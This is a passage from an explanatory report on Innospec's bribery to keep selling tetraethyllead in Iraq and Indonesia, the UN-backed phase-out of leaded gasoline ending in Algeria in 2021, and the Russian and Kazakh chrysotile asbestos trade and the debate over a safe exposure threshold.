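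After the programme ended, Alcor agreed to supply Iraq for three years. Between 2005 and 2007 it delivered 5,932 tons for $82.3 million. Iraqi officials asked for 2 percent before they would arrange payment for a shipment, and Alcor raised Naaman's commission to cover it. Alcor also paid for officials' trips, including one man's honeymoon in Thailand.

In 2006 Iraq tested MMT, a competitor's manganese additive that could have replaced some of the TEL. Innospec paid Naaman $155,000 to make sure the test failed. In February 2007 he sent the company the oil ministry's unfavourable report and took credit for the result. Innospec signed a second long-term agreement with Iraq in January 2008 but never carried it out, because American investigators were already looking into the bribes.

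The SEC's figures for the two countries, in millions of dollars, are:

| Sales | Bribes paid | Bribes promised | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Oil for Food contracts, 2000–03 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 45.8 | 23.1 |
| Iraq, later sales, 2004–08 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 82.3 | 15.4 |
| Indonesia, 2000–05 | 2.9 | none listed | 48.6 | 21.5 |
| Total | 6.3 | 2.9 | 176.7 | 60.1 |

The Indonesian revenue is much lower than the Court of Appeal's $170 million because the SEC counted only sales that it connected to particular bribes.

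### Guilty pleas and penalties

The Justice Department referred the Indonesian payments to Britain's Serious Fraud Office in October 2007. Innospec denied wrongdoing at first but cooperated from early 2008. Its internal investigation found more payments in Indonesia, according to A&O Shearman, a law firm that keeps a database of such cases.

On 18 March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington to defrauding the UN and bribing Iraqi officials, and admitted breaking the American embargo on Cuba. The same day its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London to corruption in Indonesia. The company agreed to pay $40.2 million: $14.1 million to the Justice Department, $12.7 million to the Serious Fraud Office, $11.2 million to the SEC and $2.2 million to the US Treasury.

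That was about $20 million less than the profit in the table. The SEC had asked for all $60.1 million, then waived most of it because Innospec could not pay. Prosecutors thought the penalties could otherwise have exceeded $400 million in the United States and $150 million in Britain, according to FCPA Professor's *Lord Justice Thomas's Innospec Sentencing Remarks* (2010). Thomas, the English judge, reluctantly approved the British fine, which he called "wholly inadequate". Innospec had also spent more than $32 million on the investigations.

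The trials of individuals took another five years. The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* lists these sentences:

- Dennis Kerrison, chief executive until 2005: four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three
- Paul Jennings, his successor: two years
- Miltiades Papachristos, who promoted Octel's newer additives in Asia: 18 months
- David Turner, the business director, who testified for the prosecution: 16 months, suspended, with 300 hours of unpaid work
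- Suroso Atmomartoyo, whom a Jakarta court convicted in 2015 of taking $190,000: five years
- Willy Sebastian Lim, the former owner of the Indonesian agency: three years

The office lists no conviction of Sudibyo.

### Did the bribes keep lead in gasoline?

Judge Goymer, who sentenced the four British defendants, called Indonesia's delay in going unleaded a "direct consequence" of what the company had done, in remarks published in *Supersize me* (Vitou and Kovalevsky, 2014). Kerrison's lawyers argued that Indonesia kept using lead largely because it could not upgrade its refineries, and that Innospec had a monopoly on TEL anyway. The Court of Appeal replied that whether Indonesia could afford the upgrade was essentially irrelevant, because the company had paid bribes to extend the use of a harmful product. That is a good basis for deciding Kerrison's prison sentence, but it leaves open how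 much sooner Indonesia would have switched without the bribes.

The monopoly argument counts against the company. Octel had few rivals in TEL, so it had less to gain than a supplier with many rivals from bribing officials to choose its product over a competitor's. It stood to gain mainly if Indonesia used more TEL or used it for longer. The bonus per ton and the "Lead Defense" money fit that aim.

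Investigators can trace only a short delay to particular payments, though. Indonesia meant to switch to unleaded gasoline in January 2005 and, according to the SEC, did so that year. Judging by the bonuses, it bought at least 5,200 tons of tetraethyllead in 2000. At that rate, the 446 tons it ordered in January 2005 would have lasted about a month. Officials may have put off the decision in earlier years because of the bribes, but nobody has established by how long.

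Most of the bribes in Iraq probably did little to prolong the use of lead. Saddam Hussein's government demanded 10 percent from suppliers of all kinds of goods, and later officials wanted 2 percent to process orders that Iraq had already agreed to place. The payments to sabotage the MMT test were the exception, because a good result could have cut Iraq's demand for TEL in 2008. The SEC says the sabotage worked. Goymer was less sure, and said only that the people who approved the payments had intended it to work.

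Leaded gasoline also lasted well past 2000 in Iran, South Africa and Venezuela, countries not covered by the charges against Innospec. Old refineries and old cars could keep a country using it without any bribery. In Indonesia, the payments probably added months, and possibly more, to a delay that had other causes.

### The company's account

Octel presented TEL as a business it was winding down with care. In its *2000 Annual Report*, the company promised to manage the decline "profitably and responsibly", and in its *2002 Annual Report* it described its mission as turning a declining TEL business into a growing one in specialty chemicals. Its 1999 filing referred to the "alleged harmful effects" of leaded gasoline, three years after the United States banned the fuel for road vehicles.

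Octel developed substitutes, including PLUTOcen, an iron-based additive that it tested in Indonesia but never sold there. Prosecutors at the 2014 trial said that managers promoted such products only enough to avoid being left behind when TEL ended. After the guilty pleas, the company called the bribery "deeply regrettable" and said it had changed its procedures, according to Watimas' *Innospec chemicals firm fined $12.7m in bribery case* (2010).

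Innospec kept its TEL business. O'Brien's *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report* collects passages about the additive from the company's reports for 2020. The market for TEL in ordinary cars lasted until Algeria's last sales in 2021.

### What stopping earlier could have done

If Octel had announced in December 1998 that it would stop delivering TEL for cars in December 2002, refiners would have had four years to install equipment, arrange supplies of ethanol or prepare to import unleaded gasoline. If Octel's sales would otherwise have fallen by 15 percent a year, the rate at which its managers expected the market to shrink, then 52 percent (0.85⁴) of all the TEL it would ever sell after 1998 would have been sold after December 2002. Stopping then could have kept as much as half of the lead in its post-1998 sales out of the air.

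The real saving would have been smaller. Chinese producers might have taken over some customers, and refiners would have stocked up before the deadline. Some poor countries would have had to close refineries and pay for imported fuel. But a new TEL supply chain would have been a bad investment in a market that was halving every four years, so other producers probably would not have replaced Octel completely.

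Octel had little reason to give up TEL voluntarily. TEL brought in most of its revenue, and Goymer noted that each extra year of sales gave the company time to develop an alternative. Octel had also just told its shareholders that it would get as much cash as possible out of TEL.

The British government could have cut off much of the world's TEL supply by banning its export for use in cars, because Octel's main factory was in Britain, at Ellesmere Port. Britain banned leaded gasoline at home in 2000 but let the exports continue. Evans (2010), in *Chemical firm Innospec admits bribing foreign officials*, pointed out that the company was selling abroad a chemical too poisonous for the British public to buy. The court cases don't record why ministers allowed this, but some reasons are easy to guess: Octel had 1,118 employees in Britain at the end of 1998, foreign governments were asking for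 TEL, and the children who breathed the lead lived in other countries.

British and American prosecutors later punished the bribery, but selling TEL to a willing foreign refinery remained legal. They kept the penalties low enough for Innospec, the main supplier of TEL, to stay in business. Thomas accepted this partly to protect employees who had done nothing wrong.

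## From sub-Saharan Africa to Algeria: the last countries to sell leaded gasoline

In September 2002, governments, oil companies and campaign groups set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles at a UN summit in Johannesburg. Its first task was to end the sale of leaded gasoline in the poorer countries where Octel still had customers. The partnership had no treaty behind it and no power to punish anyone. Any organisation that supported its mission could join for free, and UNEP ran the partnership's office in Nairobi.

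UN sources give different figures for how many countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* gives 117 and says that the partnership supported 86 of them. Guterres (2021), in *Secretary-General's message on the global phase-out of leaded petrol*, said that 86 countries were using it when the campaign began, and press reports gave the same number. He probably mistook the number of countries helped for the number of users. *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation that consultants wrote for EPA, refers to more than 100 users in 2002 and counts 77 countries helped by 2009, a number that could easily have grown to 86 by 2021. A 2011 UNEP flyer gives a third figure, 82 users in 2002, which may leave out countries that sold both leaded and unleaded gasoline, but UNEP did not explain it.

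### The Dakar deadline

Africa had a deadline for ending the use of leaded gasoline before the partnership existed. In June 2001 the World Bank brought almost 200 officials, refiners, scientists and campaigners to a conference in Dakar, Senegal. Gasoline in most of sub-Saharan Africa then contained about 0.8 grams of lead per litre, more than five times the limit that West Germany had set for 1976. The participants' declaration, included in the World Bank's record of the conference, called for an average of no more than 0.4 grams by 2002 and 0.2 grams by 2003, and for every country in the region to stop using leaded gasoline by 2005. The participants could not bind their governments, and the organisers expected that persuading them would be the hard part.

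The oil industry supported them. Frank Sprow, a vice president of ExxonMobil, opened the conference on behalf of IPIECA, the industry's environmental association, and said it wanted leaded gasoline gone from every country. ExxonMobil sold fuel and lubricants in about 45 African countries and part-owned refineries in four countries south of the Sahara. It had already made the same change in the United States, Japan and Europe, and it had little to lose because it could sell gasoline with or without lead. Octel, which made the lead additive and had a great deal to lose, stayed out of the partnership.

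The organisers divided the region according to where its gasoline came from:

| Group | Countries | Main refining centres |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 12 | Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Senegal |
| Nigeria and its neighbours | 4 | Nigeria |
| West Central Africa | 8 | Cameroon, Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon |
| Southern Africa | 13 | Angola, South Africa |
| East Africa | 11 | Kenya |

Ten of the region's 48 countries had its main refineries. If Kenya's refinery stopped adding lead, drivers in Uganda and Rwanda who bought its gasoline would stop burning lead. The declaration asked countries in each group to adopt the same fuel standards, so that a refinery could make one product for all of them. It also encouraged countries with their own import terminals to phase out lead sooner than the others.

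### What a country had to do to switch

A country that imported all its gasoline could switch quickly. It had to order unleaded fuel, use up the old stock and flush the tanks and pipes. According to EPA, some countries finished within weeks, partly because unleaded gasoline had become cheaper and easier to find as more of the world switched.

Phasing out lead was harder for countries with refineries. The simplest refineries mostly separate crude oil into its parts and have few ways to raise octane without lead, while more complex ones also convert heavy oil into lighter products and have more options. A refinery could buy better raw material, modify its equipment or blend in ethanol or another additive, and a government could help by lowering the octane it required. Studies from the 1990s put the cost of removing lead at one to three US cents per litre. By 2011 estimates ranged from less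 than a tenth of a cent to two cents, and some refineries quickly recovered the cost of new equipment because it made them more efficient.

A government also had to choose how quickly to phase out lead. It could order refineries to stop adding it immediately, and the lead left in the supply system would disappear over several months. Or it could allow leaded and unleaded gasoline to be sold from separate tanks and pumps for up to ten years, roughly as rich countries had done. The Dakar deadline left little time for the second method.

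When some refineries refused to make unleaded gasoline, UNEP staff urged the governments buying from them to import it from the world market instead, so the refineries risked losing those customers. Oil engineers in the partnership also worked out small changes that would let particular African refineries stop using lead.

Many drivers and officials feared that unleaded gasoline would ruin old engines by wearing out their valves. The same fear had led the EPA to keep a trace of lead in American gasoline, and it could be a bigger obstacle in countries that import many used cars. The partnership set up a working group on valve wear and published a study to show that the fear was unfounded, but it still had to repeat the point in one country after another.

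Evidence from other countries helped persuade governments. In Thailand, researchers found average blood lead among Bangkok's traffic police fell from 28 micrograms per decilitre in 1993 to under 6 in 2000, as the country removed lead from its gasoline. They valued the health benefits at $280 million and the cost of the change at $8 million. UNEP also paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. One African participant told the EPA's evaluators that people at home had not taken leaded gasoline seriously at all before the Dakar conference.

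At partnership meetings, UNEP staff showed a map with countries that still sold leaded gasoline in red and the others in blue. Several people told the evaluators that governments moved faster because they did not want to be the last in their region.

### Sub-Saharan Africa finishes on time

By March 2003, 22 more African countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, had or were drafting plans to end leaded gasoline in 2005 or 2006, according to ITDP (2003), a group that promotes cleaner transport. EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007) reports that all 49 sub-Saharan countries, home to 733 million people, had stopped refining and importing leaded gasoline by the end of 2005. South Africa was due to complete the switch on 1 January 2006, according to UN News' *In environmental milestone, Sub-Saharan Africa free of leaded fuel*. In 2002, the only lead-free country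 in the region had been Sudan, which had never added lead and whose drivers made do with low-octane gasoline.

Japan, a much richer country, had missed its deadline by twelve years, but it had started when few refineries made unleaded gasoline and carmakers were still developing engines for it. By 2001, more than 80 percent of the gasoline sold worldwide was unleaded. African governments could buy a product that other countries had paid to develop, and a few refineries supplied much of the region.

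It is harder to say how much the partnership sped up the phase-out. Its lead campaign cost only about $6 million between 2002 and 2011, not counting the staff time and travel that partners donated. Two consultants hired by UNEP's evaluation office, David and Hazel Todd, judged in 2010 that the region would have needed at least ten years instead of five without the partnership, but they could not test this. Most of Latin America had switched before the partnership became active there, so countries could do it without this kind of help. The EPA's evaluators assumed, rather than tested, that the campaign had worked, and they interviewed 41 people chosen because they had taken part in it or knew it well.

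The partnership probably brought the date forward, because it gave governments information and contacts that many of them lacked. But the Dakar conference had already set the deadline, and the oil industry already supported it.

The Todds also recommended that future partnerships agree on ways to check compliance and, where possible, penalise violators. Without such checks, some leaded gasoline may have remained on sale after a country declared itself unleaded.

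### The last six countries

Once it was clear that sub-Saharan Africa would finish on time, the partnership set a target of 2008 for the rest of the world. Its members knew some countries would probably miss the date but thought a later one would encourage delay. Thirteen countries were still using leaded gasoline in 2009, and six in January 2011.

The obstacles in those thirteen countries varied widely, judging by a 2009 plan that the EPA's evaluators published without the countries' names. One government had committed to upgrading its refinery and had funding available. Another country was too dangerous for a workshop. In a third, UNEP was still looking for contacts in the right ministries. A fourth had apparently already stopped selling leaded gasoline and only needed a law to ban it.

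UNEP listed what the last six were selling in January 2011. For most of them, news reports give only a rough date for the end:

| Country | On sale in January 2011 | End of leaded sales |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Leaded only | By 2016 |
| Myanmar | Leaded only | By 2016 |
| Afghanistan | Leaded only | By 2016 |
| Iraq | Leaded and unleaded | After the first three, before Algeria |
| Yemen | Leaded and unleaded | After the first three, before Algeria |
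| Algeria | Leaded and unleaded | July 2021 |

The 2016 date comes from *World eliminates leaded petrol in 'huge milestone' for health, environment* (2021), an AFP news story, and the order of the others comes from DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

War was the obvious obstacle in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. A country that imports its gasoline can in principle switch to unleaded within weeks, but only if its government controls what fuel crosses the border and has officials free to manage the switch. Iraq also had its own refineries, which had been using Innospec's TEL.

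UNEP says North Korea's officials were eager to switch from leaded gasoline when they met its staff, so the obstacle was more likely what the country could refine or afford to import. For Myanmar, DW gives only the general explanation that poorer countries struggled more with the switch.

The LEAD Group, an Australian campaign organisation, looked for what the remaining users had in common. Cooper's *Leaded Vehicular Fuel and the Global Effort to Eliminate Lead Poisoning* compared leaded and unleaded countries on seven international indices, using data from around 2006 and from 2010. The leaded countries were more corrupt and less democratic, and both differences had grown by 2010. Cooper noted that this did not prove cause. With only six countries left, several of them at war or isolated, the comparison cannot separate the effect of corruption from that of their other problems. But it fits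 what prosecutors found about Innospec's sales in Iraq.

By then the partnership was losing interest in lead. Gethin-Damon (2011), in *Turning the tide at Nairobi*, describes its October 2011 meeting, which he attended for the LEAD Group. UNEP's speakers treated the phase-out as achieved and wanted to move on to sulphur in fuel. They said Innospec planned to stop supplying TEL for cars in 2012, after which the last six countries would use up their stocks. Gethin-Damon proposed pressing Innospec to stop sooner, but few people at the meeting were interested. Rob de Jong, who ran the campaign at UNEP, later signed the LEAD Group's letter to the company.

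Moving on made some sense, since UNEP put the unleaded share of the world's gasoline at 99.9 percent and staff time could probably do more good elsewhere. But in 2011 *Getting the Lead Out*, by NRDC, an American environmental group that helped found the partnership, announced that leaded gasoline would be gone by 2013, and it lasted eight years longer.

UNEP says that Innospec strongly resisted the campaign in some of the remaining countries. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that Inger Andersen, UNEP's director, said in 2021 that some of UNEP's local partners had received threats. The methods that had worked in Africa were also weaker in these countries. A map with a few countries marked in red was unlikely to embarrass a government at war, and a country with its own state refineries did not have to follow its neighbours.

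### Algeria

Algeria was a large oil producer with a working government, and it had been selling some unleaded gasoline for years. In 2011 it was the only one of the six with an official end date, 2013, which it missed by eight years.

Algeria's main obstacle seems to have been its refineries. The state oil company, Sonatrach, made leaded gasoline, while the country imported unleaded. On 28 September 2020 the energy ministry announced that service stations would stop selling leaded premium from 2021, as Dzair Tube's *Stations services* reported. The ministry mentioned the harm to the environment and that most countries no longer made or used the fuel. Sonatrach would drop most of its leaded premium or make it without lead, at an octane rating above 92. Algeria could then save money by no longer importing unleaded gasoline.

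Algeria spent the next ten months cleaning lead out of its storage tanks and distribution network. On 21 June 2021 the energy minister, Mohamed Arkab, announced that unleaded would be the only gasoline on sale from July. The Maghreb Times' *Algeria no more normal and super gasoline from this date* reported that unleaded would replace both older grades, "normal" and "super", at the same service stations and an unchanged price of 45 dinars a litre. Petroleum Africa's *Algeria to Standardize Unleaded Fuel Use* (2021) gave the same start date.

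Fuels & Lubes instead reports that the ministry planned to let Sonatrach keep selling leaded gasoline until the end of 2021. The two accounts could both be right if unleaded was to be available everywhere from July and old stock had to be cleared by December, but none of the reports confirms this. Algeria's last supplies ran out before then, in July, according to UNEP (2021), which announced the worldwide end of leaded gasoline on 30 August.

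Rachid Nadil, the head of Algeria's hydrocarbons regulator, said that Sonatrach's refineries had raised their output of unleaded gasoline to prevent shortages, according to BBC News. Once the company could make enough, Algeria finished the phase-out in less than a year. This suggests that the country's long delay had more to do with Sonatrach's refineries than with drivers or their old cars.

### How many deaths did the phase-out prevent?

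UNEP's estimate that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million deaths a year comes from a paper it commissioned from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield of California State University. The *Journal of Environmental Health* published it in December 2011. Tsai and Hatfield reviewed existing studies and combined them in a single model for the whole world, rather than counting deaths country by country.

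The model covers direct harm to health from lead in city air, and indirect harm from lead lowering children's intelligence, which reduces their lifetime earnings. It also links lead to crime. Tsai and Hatfield put a money value on all of these and estimated a benefit of $2.45 trillion a year, which The LEAD Group reports as 4.27 percent of the world's economic output. The yearly total also included about 320 million IQ points, 58 million crimes prevented, and the lives of 125,000 children among the 1.2 million lives saved.

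Hatfield said the figures in their first draft had looked too high to them, and that they became more confident after finding support for their approach in other research. Experts reviewed the paper before publication. But EPA, one of the partnership's largest funders, stated that it had not checked the study for technical accuracy and did not endorse its findings.

The numbers are rough because a model like this has to apply results from places that researchers have studied to places they haven't, where diets, medical care and exposure to lead may differ. The crime figure is especially uncertain, because many things besides lead affect crime and researchers still disagree about how large lead's effect is. UNEP's flyer also misreported the 58 million crimes as 58 million fewer men in prison, which is several times the world's prison population.

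The economic total also depends heavily on income, because a lost IQ point costs more in earnings where wages are high. UNEP put the yearly benefit at over $900 billion in Asia and close to $100 billion in Africa. That leaves well over half of the $2.45 trillion for the rest of the world, most of which had given up leaded gasoline before the partnership began in 2002, so the partnership can't be credited with the whole sum.

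When Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline in 2021, UNEP announced that the end of its use "will prevent" more than 1.2 million deaths a year. That estimate covers the phase-out in every country since the 1970s, and Algeria accounts for very little of the total. If deaths were proportional to the amount of leaded gasoline in use, the 0.1 percent still on sale in 2011 would account for about 1,200 deaths a year (1.2 million × 0.001), and Algeria for only some of those. Even if newer evidence on heart disease raises these figures, most of the benefit came decades before the last sale.

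### Leaded fuel for aircraft

After UNEP's announcement, some news organisations reported that the world had stopped using leaded fuel altogether. Domonoske (2021), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, added a correction the next day to say that aircraft, racing cars and some other off-road vehicles still used it.

Small aircraft with piston engines are the most important exception. Fuels & Lubes reported that more than 167,000 of them in the United States relied on leaded gasoline in 2021. Knock is more dangerous in the air than on the road because it can make an engine fail suddenly in flight. Regulators have therefore been reluctant to withdraw leaded fuel before owners have a safe replacement.

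The US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry aim to end the use of leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep it available until that date, or until they offer an approved unleaded fuel that nearly all piston aircraft can use. In Alaska, the date is the end of 2032.

The European Union set an earlier deadline. Since 1 May 2025, companies there have needed an authorisation to blend TEL into aviation gasoline. This is not a complete ban, because a company that applied in time may continue while the European Commission considers its application. As of October 2026, the American deadline is still four years away.

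## Russia, Kazakhstan and the Asian market for chrysotile

Dozens of countries, mostly in Asia, still buy chrysotile, and four countries mine it on a large scale. By comparison, only six countries still sold leaded gasoline by 2011. According to CNA, the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), a campaign group, counted 72 countries and territories with national asbestos bans in September 2025, but the largest users are not among them.

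World use was about 2 million tons in 2000 and, by Flanagan's estimate, still about 2 million in 2010. Most of this century's decline happened over the next five years or so. From 2015 to 2024, use stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 million tons a year, according to Flanagan's later figures.

### Output by country

Flanagan gives these figures for the mines, in thousands of tons:

| Country | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
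|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 790 | 708 | 750 | 630 | 600 |
| Kazakhstan | 211 | 227 | 250 | 250 | 255 |
| China | 140 | 130 | 160 | 196 | 200 |
| Brazil | 12 | 77 | 172 | 183 | 189 |
| World | 1,160 | 1,150 | 1,330 | 1,260 | 1,240 |

Russian output fell by 190,000 tons over these years, while the other three countries together raised theirs by about 280,000. Russia's share of the world total fell from 68 to 48 percent. Its mines seem to have lost more business to foreign mines than to bans or substitutes. Brazil, which was mining for export, gained the most.

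None of the four countries will run out of asbestos soon. Flanagan puts Russia's reserves at 110 million tons, which would last about 180 years at the 2023 rate of production.

### Did Russian output halve?

In 2025 Flanagan estimated that Russia had produced 600,000 tons of chrysotile in 2024. In February 2026 he lowered that figure to 306,900 tons and put 2025 production at about 310,000. If the new figures are right, the world's largest producer lost half its output in a year. His estimate of 930,000 tons for world use in 2025 depends heavily on the new Russian figures.

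The low world totals are probably wrong. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, Kazan-Allen (2026) says she asked "an informed source" about the drop. The source called the totals "a bit of a mirage" and said newer data showed Russia producing at typical levels. Kazan-Allen, who writes for IBAS, does not name the source, but the source's phrase "we've since received updated data" suggests someone who helps compile the statistics. Her account is more credible because she campaigns against asbestos and had reason to want the collapse to be real.

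Idoine, Raycraft and colleagues (2026) put Russia's 2024 production at 600,000 tons in *World Mineral Production 2020–24*, the British Geological Survey's yearbook. This is only weak confirmation, because they mark the number as an estimate and may have carried it forward from 2023, when their figure was identical.

Initial figures for Russia are often unreliable. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2024), where Flanagan works, first put Russian output at 750,000 tons for 2022 and 630,000 for 2023. Flanagan later revised these to 630,000 and 600,000. Both revisions were downward, so a low number for 2024 is not absurd, but neither cut the figure by anywhere near half. The 2024 count of 306,900 tons may have left out one of Russia's two producers, since it is not far from what the larger one mines alone, but this is only a guess.

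An error in the figure for Russian output would also distort the figure for world use, because statisticians calculate each country's asbestos use as its output plus imports minus exports. IBAS's *Dramatic Fall in Asbestos Production* describes an earlier case in which USGS lowered its output figures for Russia and China but seems to have left their export figures almost unchanged. This made the two countries' calculated use much lower than before, although nobody had observed them using less.

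If Russia really mined about 600,000 tons in 2025, the world used about 1.2 million tons (930,000 + 290,000), which is within the range of the previous ten years. Use would then have fallen by about 40 percent since 2000 instead of nearly 55 percent, and almost none of that fall would be recent.

A correction to the 2024 figure would belong in USGS's *2024 Minerals Yearbook, volume III, Area Reports — International* (2026), a data release of 31 August that covers output from 2020 to 2024. According to USGS's *Asbestos Statistics and Information*, the agency has paused posting its separate yearbook tables while it moves them to a new platform. The collapse in Russian output should count as unconfirmed unless a revised official figure supports it.

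### The mining companies and their towns

A handful of companies mine nearly all the world's chrysotile. Kazan-Allen, in *Crisis for Russia's Asbestos Producers?*, cites Russian sources for each one's share of the 1.248 million tons mined in 2023, and the tonnages follow from those shares:

| Company | Country | Share | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orenburg Minerals | Russia | 28% | 349,000 |
| Kostanay Minerals | Kazakhstan | 20% | 250,000 |
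| Uralasbest | Russia | 19% | 237,000 |
| Qinghai Chuang and others | China | 17% | 212,000 |
| Sama-Eternit | Brazil | 16% | 200,000 |

Uralasbest operates in the Urals town of Asbest, which is named after the mineral. Oblastnaya Gazeta (2025), a regional newspaper, marked the 140th anniversary of the deposit's discovery with a friendly feature on the company. The pit is 11.5 kilometres long, 2.5 kilometres wide and more than 370 metres deep. Kovalevskiy, Schonfeld and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparison of mortality in Asbest city and the Sverdlovsk region* that many residents work in mining and processing chrysotile. Orenburg Minerals and Kostanay Minerals are similarly important to the smaller towns of Yasny and Zhitikara.

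The jobs are dangerous but, by local standards, worth keeping. Russian law let men retire at 50 after ten years in harmful conditions, and women at 45 after seven and a half. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* (Olsson, Schüz and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the Asbest workers in a long-running health study stayed on because wages were better than the pension. A ban would cost these people their wages, and a town built around one mine has few other employers.

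Chrysotile is a small business for Russia as a whole. Importing countries paid between $480 and $500 a ton for Russian fibre from 2022 to 2025, so the entire 2023 output was worth about $300 million.

Most of that money has to come from abroad. Kazan-Allen reports that Russia's own use fell from about 650,000 tons in 1995 to about 110,000 in 2023. That left some 490,000 tons, or four-fifths of that year's output, to export or stockpile. Kazakhstan depends on foreign buyers even more. If its roughly 20 million people used as much asbestos per head as Russians do, they would need only about 15,000 of the 250,000 tons that Kostanay Minerals produces.

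Uralasbest has tried to secure some domestic demand by controlling a customer, Belgorodasbestocement, one of Russia's largest makers of chrysotile cement. That company's net profit fell from 77.1 million roubles in 2024 to 874,000 in 2025, and it lost 53.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Белгородасбестоцемент» ушел в убыток и снизил выручку на 12% в первом полугодии* ("Belgorodasbestocement made a loss and its revenue fell 12% in the first half").

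Exporting has become harder too. Yuri Kozlov, Uralasbest's general director, complained in December 2024 of bureaucracy and repeated disruption to rail shipments. Other Russian writers on the industry listed sanctions, substitutes, fierce competition and more than 40 years of anti-asbestos campaigning among its problems. Kazan-Allen wants the industry to fail and may exaggerate its crisis, but here she mostly repeats what people in the industry have published.

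The Russian and Kazakh governments use diplomacy to support their mines, including by voting in Geneva against trade controls on chrysotile. Russia's health ministry also paid for the largest study of the workers at Asbest.

The International Chrysotile Association represents producers abroad. Unions in the mining towns have formed an alliance, called Chrysotile, that campaigns against bans alongside the employers. Construction unions often support bans. Building and Wood Workers' International, whose members cut and remove asbestos sheets, is one of the groups demanding a ban in Malaysia. Both groups of unions are protecting their members, but a miner loses his income as soon as his mine closes, while a roofer who breathes the dust may fall ill thirty years later.

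### Why builders still buy it

India is the largest importer, buying several hundred thousand tons of fibre in a typical year. Indonesia, Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Bangladesh, Thailand and Sri Lanka have also bought substantial amounts. China uses much of what it mines.

Most of this fibre goes into corrugated cement roofing. For a family replacing thatch, an asbestos-cement sheet is cheap, keeps out heavy rain and needs only a simple frame. Steel sheet is the obvious alternative, but it rusts, especially near the sea, and makes a house hotter and noisier. Builders know how to fit asbestos cement, and shops everywhere stock it.

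Chrysotile is a minor cost in a roofing sheet, which is mostly cement and only about a tenth chrysotile by weight. With chrysotile at $490 a ton, the fibre in a ton of finished sheet costs about $49 before freight. Factories can replace it with a mixture of cellulose and a synthetic fibre such as polyvinyl alcohol. The synthetic fibre costs several times as much per kilogram, though factories need less of it, and existing production lines usually need some modification. By common estimates, the change adds 10 to 15 percent to the cost of making a sheet.

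A country can afford that, but a manufacturer that switches alone will lose customers who can barely afford a roof, because its sheets will cost more than its competitors' and look much the same. A ban solves this by raising every manufacturer's costs together. Without a ban, a buyer who prefers asbestos-free sheet has to pay extra for a benefit that goes largely to the people who make, install and eventually demolish the roof.

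### The case for controlled use

The chrysotile industry's more careful defenders accept that the fibre can be harmful. They defend controlled use by arguing that chrysotile is much less dangerous than the amphiboles and does no harm below a certain level of exposure.

Goodman, Korchevskiy and Wylie (2025) make the scientific case well in *Comparison of various methodological approaches to model asbestos thresholds for mesothelioma*. The first two work for consulting firms and the third at the University of Maryland. Their argument begins with macrophages, the cells that clean the lungs. Macrophages can swallow and remove small particles, but they fail with long, stiff fibres, and the failed attempts cause inflammation that may eventually lead to cancer.

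Chrysotile dissolves more easily than the amphiboles and tends to break into short pieces. In animal experiments, the lungs cleared half the inhaled chrysotile within days or weeks but took years to clear half of an amphibole. Chrysotile also contains far less iron, up to 2 percent compared with about 27 percent, and iron on a fibre's surface helps produce molecules that damage cells. If the body can clear small doses of chrysotile before lasting inflammation sets in, those doses might not cause mesothelioma.

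Goodman and colleagues looked for such a threshold in six groups of workers from mines and factories. They measured exposure in fibre-years: one fibre-year means breathing air with one fibre per cubic centimetre for one working year. They then fitted a straight line,

M / T × 100 = A + B × E

where M is the number of mesothelioma deaths, T the number of deaths expected from all causes, and E the average exposure in fibre-years. If A is negative, the line reaches zero deaths at an exposure of −A/B, and that point is the threshold. Since both the exposures and the small numbers of deaths are uncertain, they repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. They put the probability of a threshold at 72 percent for chrysotile outside textile mills, and its likely level at about 90 fibre-years.

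If the proposed threshold is right, ordinary dust limits would leave a wide margin of safety. The American workplace limit is 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre. Someone who worked at that limit for 40 years would accumulate 4 fibre-years, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

But a 72 percent probability leaves more than a one-in-four chance that no threshold exists, and it is based on only six groups. The Russian data also suggest a threshold below the proposed 90 fibre-years. At Asbest, researchers found an increased risk of mesothelioma from 40 fibre-years upward.

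The larger problem is that the model covers only mesothelioma, and asbestos also causes lung cancer. Four of the six groups show how different the two can look. The exposures and mesothelioma counts below come from Goodman and colleagues. The last column comes from Olsson and colleagues and compares the workers' lung cancer mortality with that of the general population, where 1 means no difference:

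| Workers | Average fibre-years | Mesothelioma cases | Lung cancer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, Canada | 600 | 33 | 1.37 |
| Balangero, Italy | 721 | 7 | 1.14 |
| Qinghai, China | 120 | 0 | 4.69 |
| Asbest, Russia (ratio for men) | 33.6 | 13 | 1.20 |

The lung cancer ratios do not rise consistently with exposure. They come from different follow-up periods, the Québec ratio covers only workers born between 1891 and 1920, and smoking habits vary between countries. The Chinese result is still hard to dismiss. In *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners*, Wang, Yano and colleagues (2013) followed 1,539 Qinghai miners for 26 years and found that they died of lung cancer at almost five times the expected rate. In the threshold model, these miners count as unharmed by chrysotile because none of them had a recorded mesothelioma.

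The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, concluded in 2009 that all forms of asbestos cause cancer in humans, and it has not changed its view since. In material that CNA quotes, the International Chrysotile Association says scientists accept that a safe threshold exists, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on where it lies, so regulators have no agreed figure on which to base a safe limit.

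### Fifty years of dust records at Asbest

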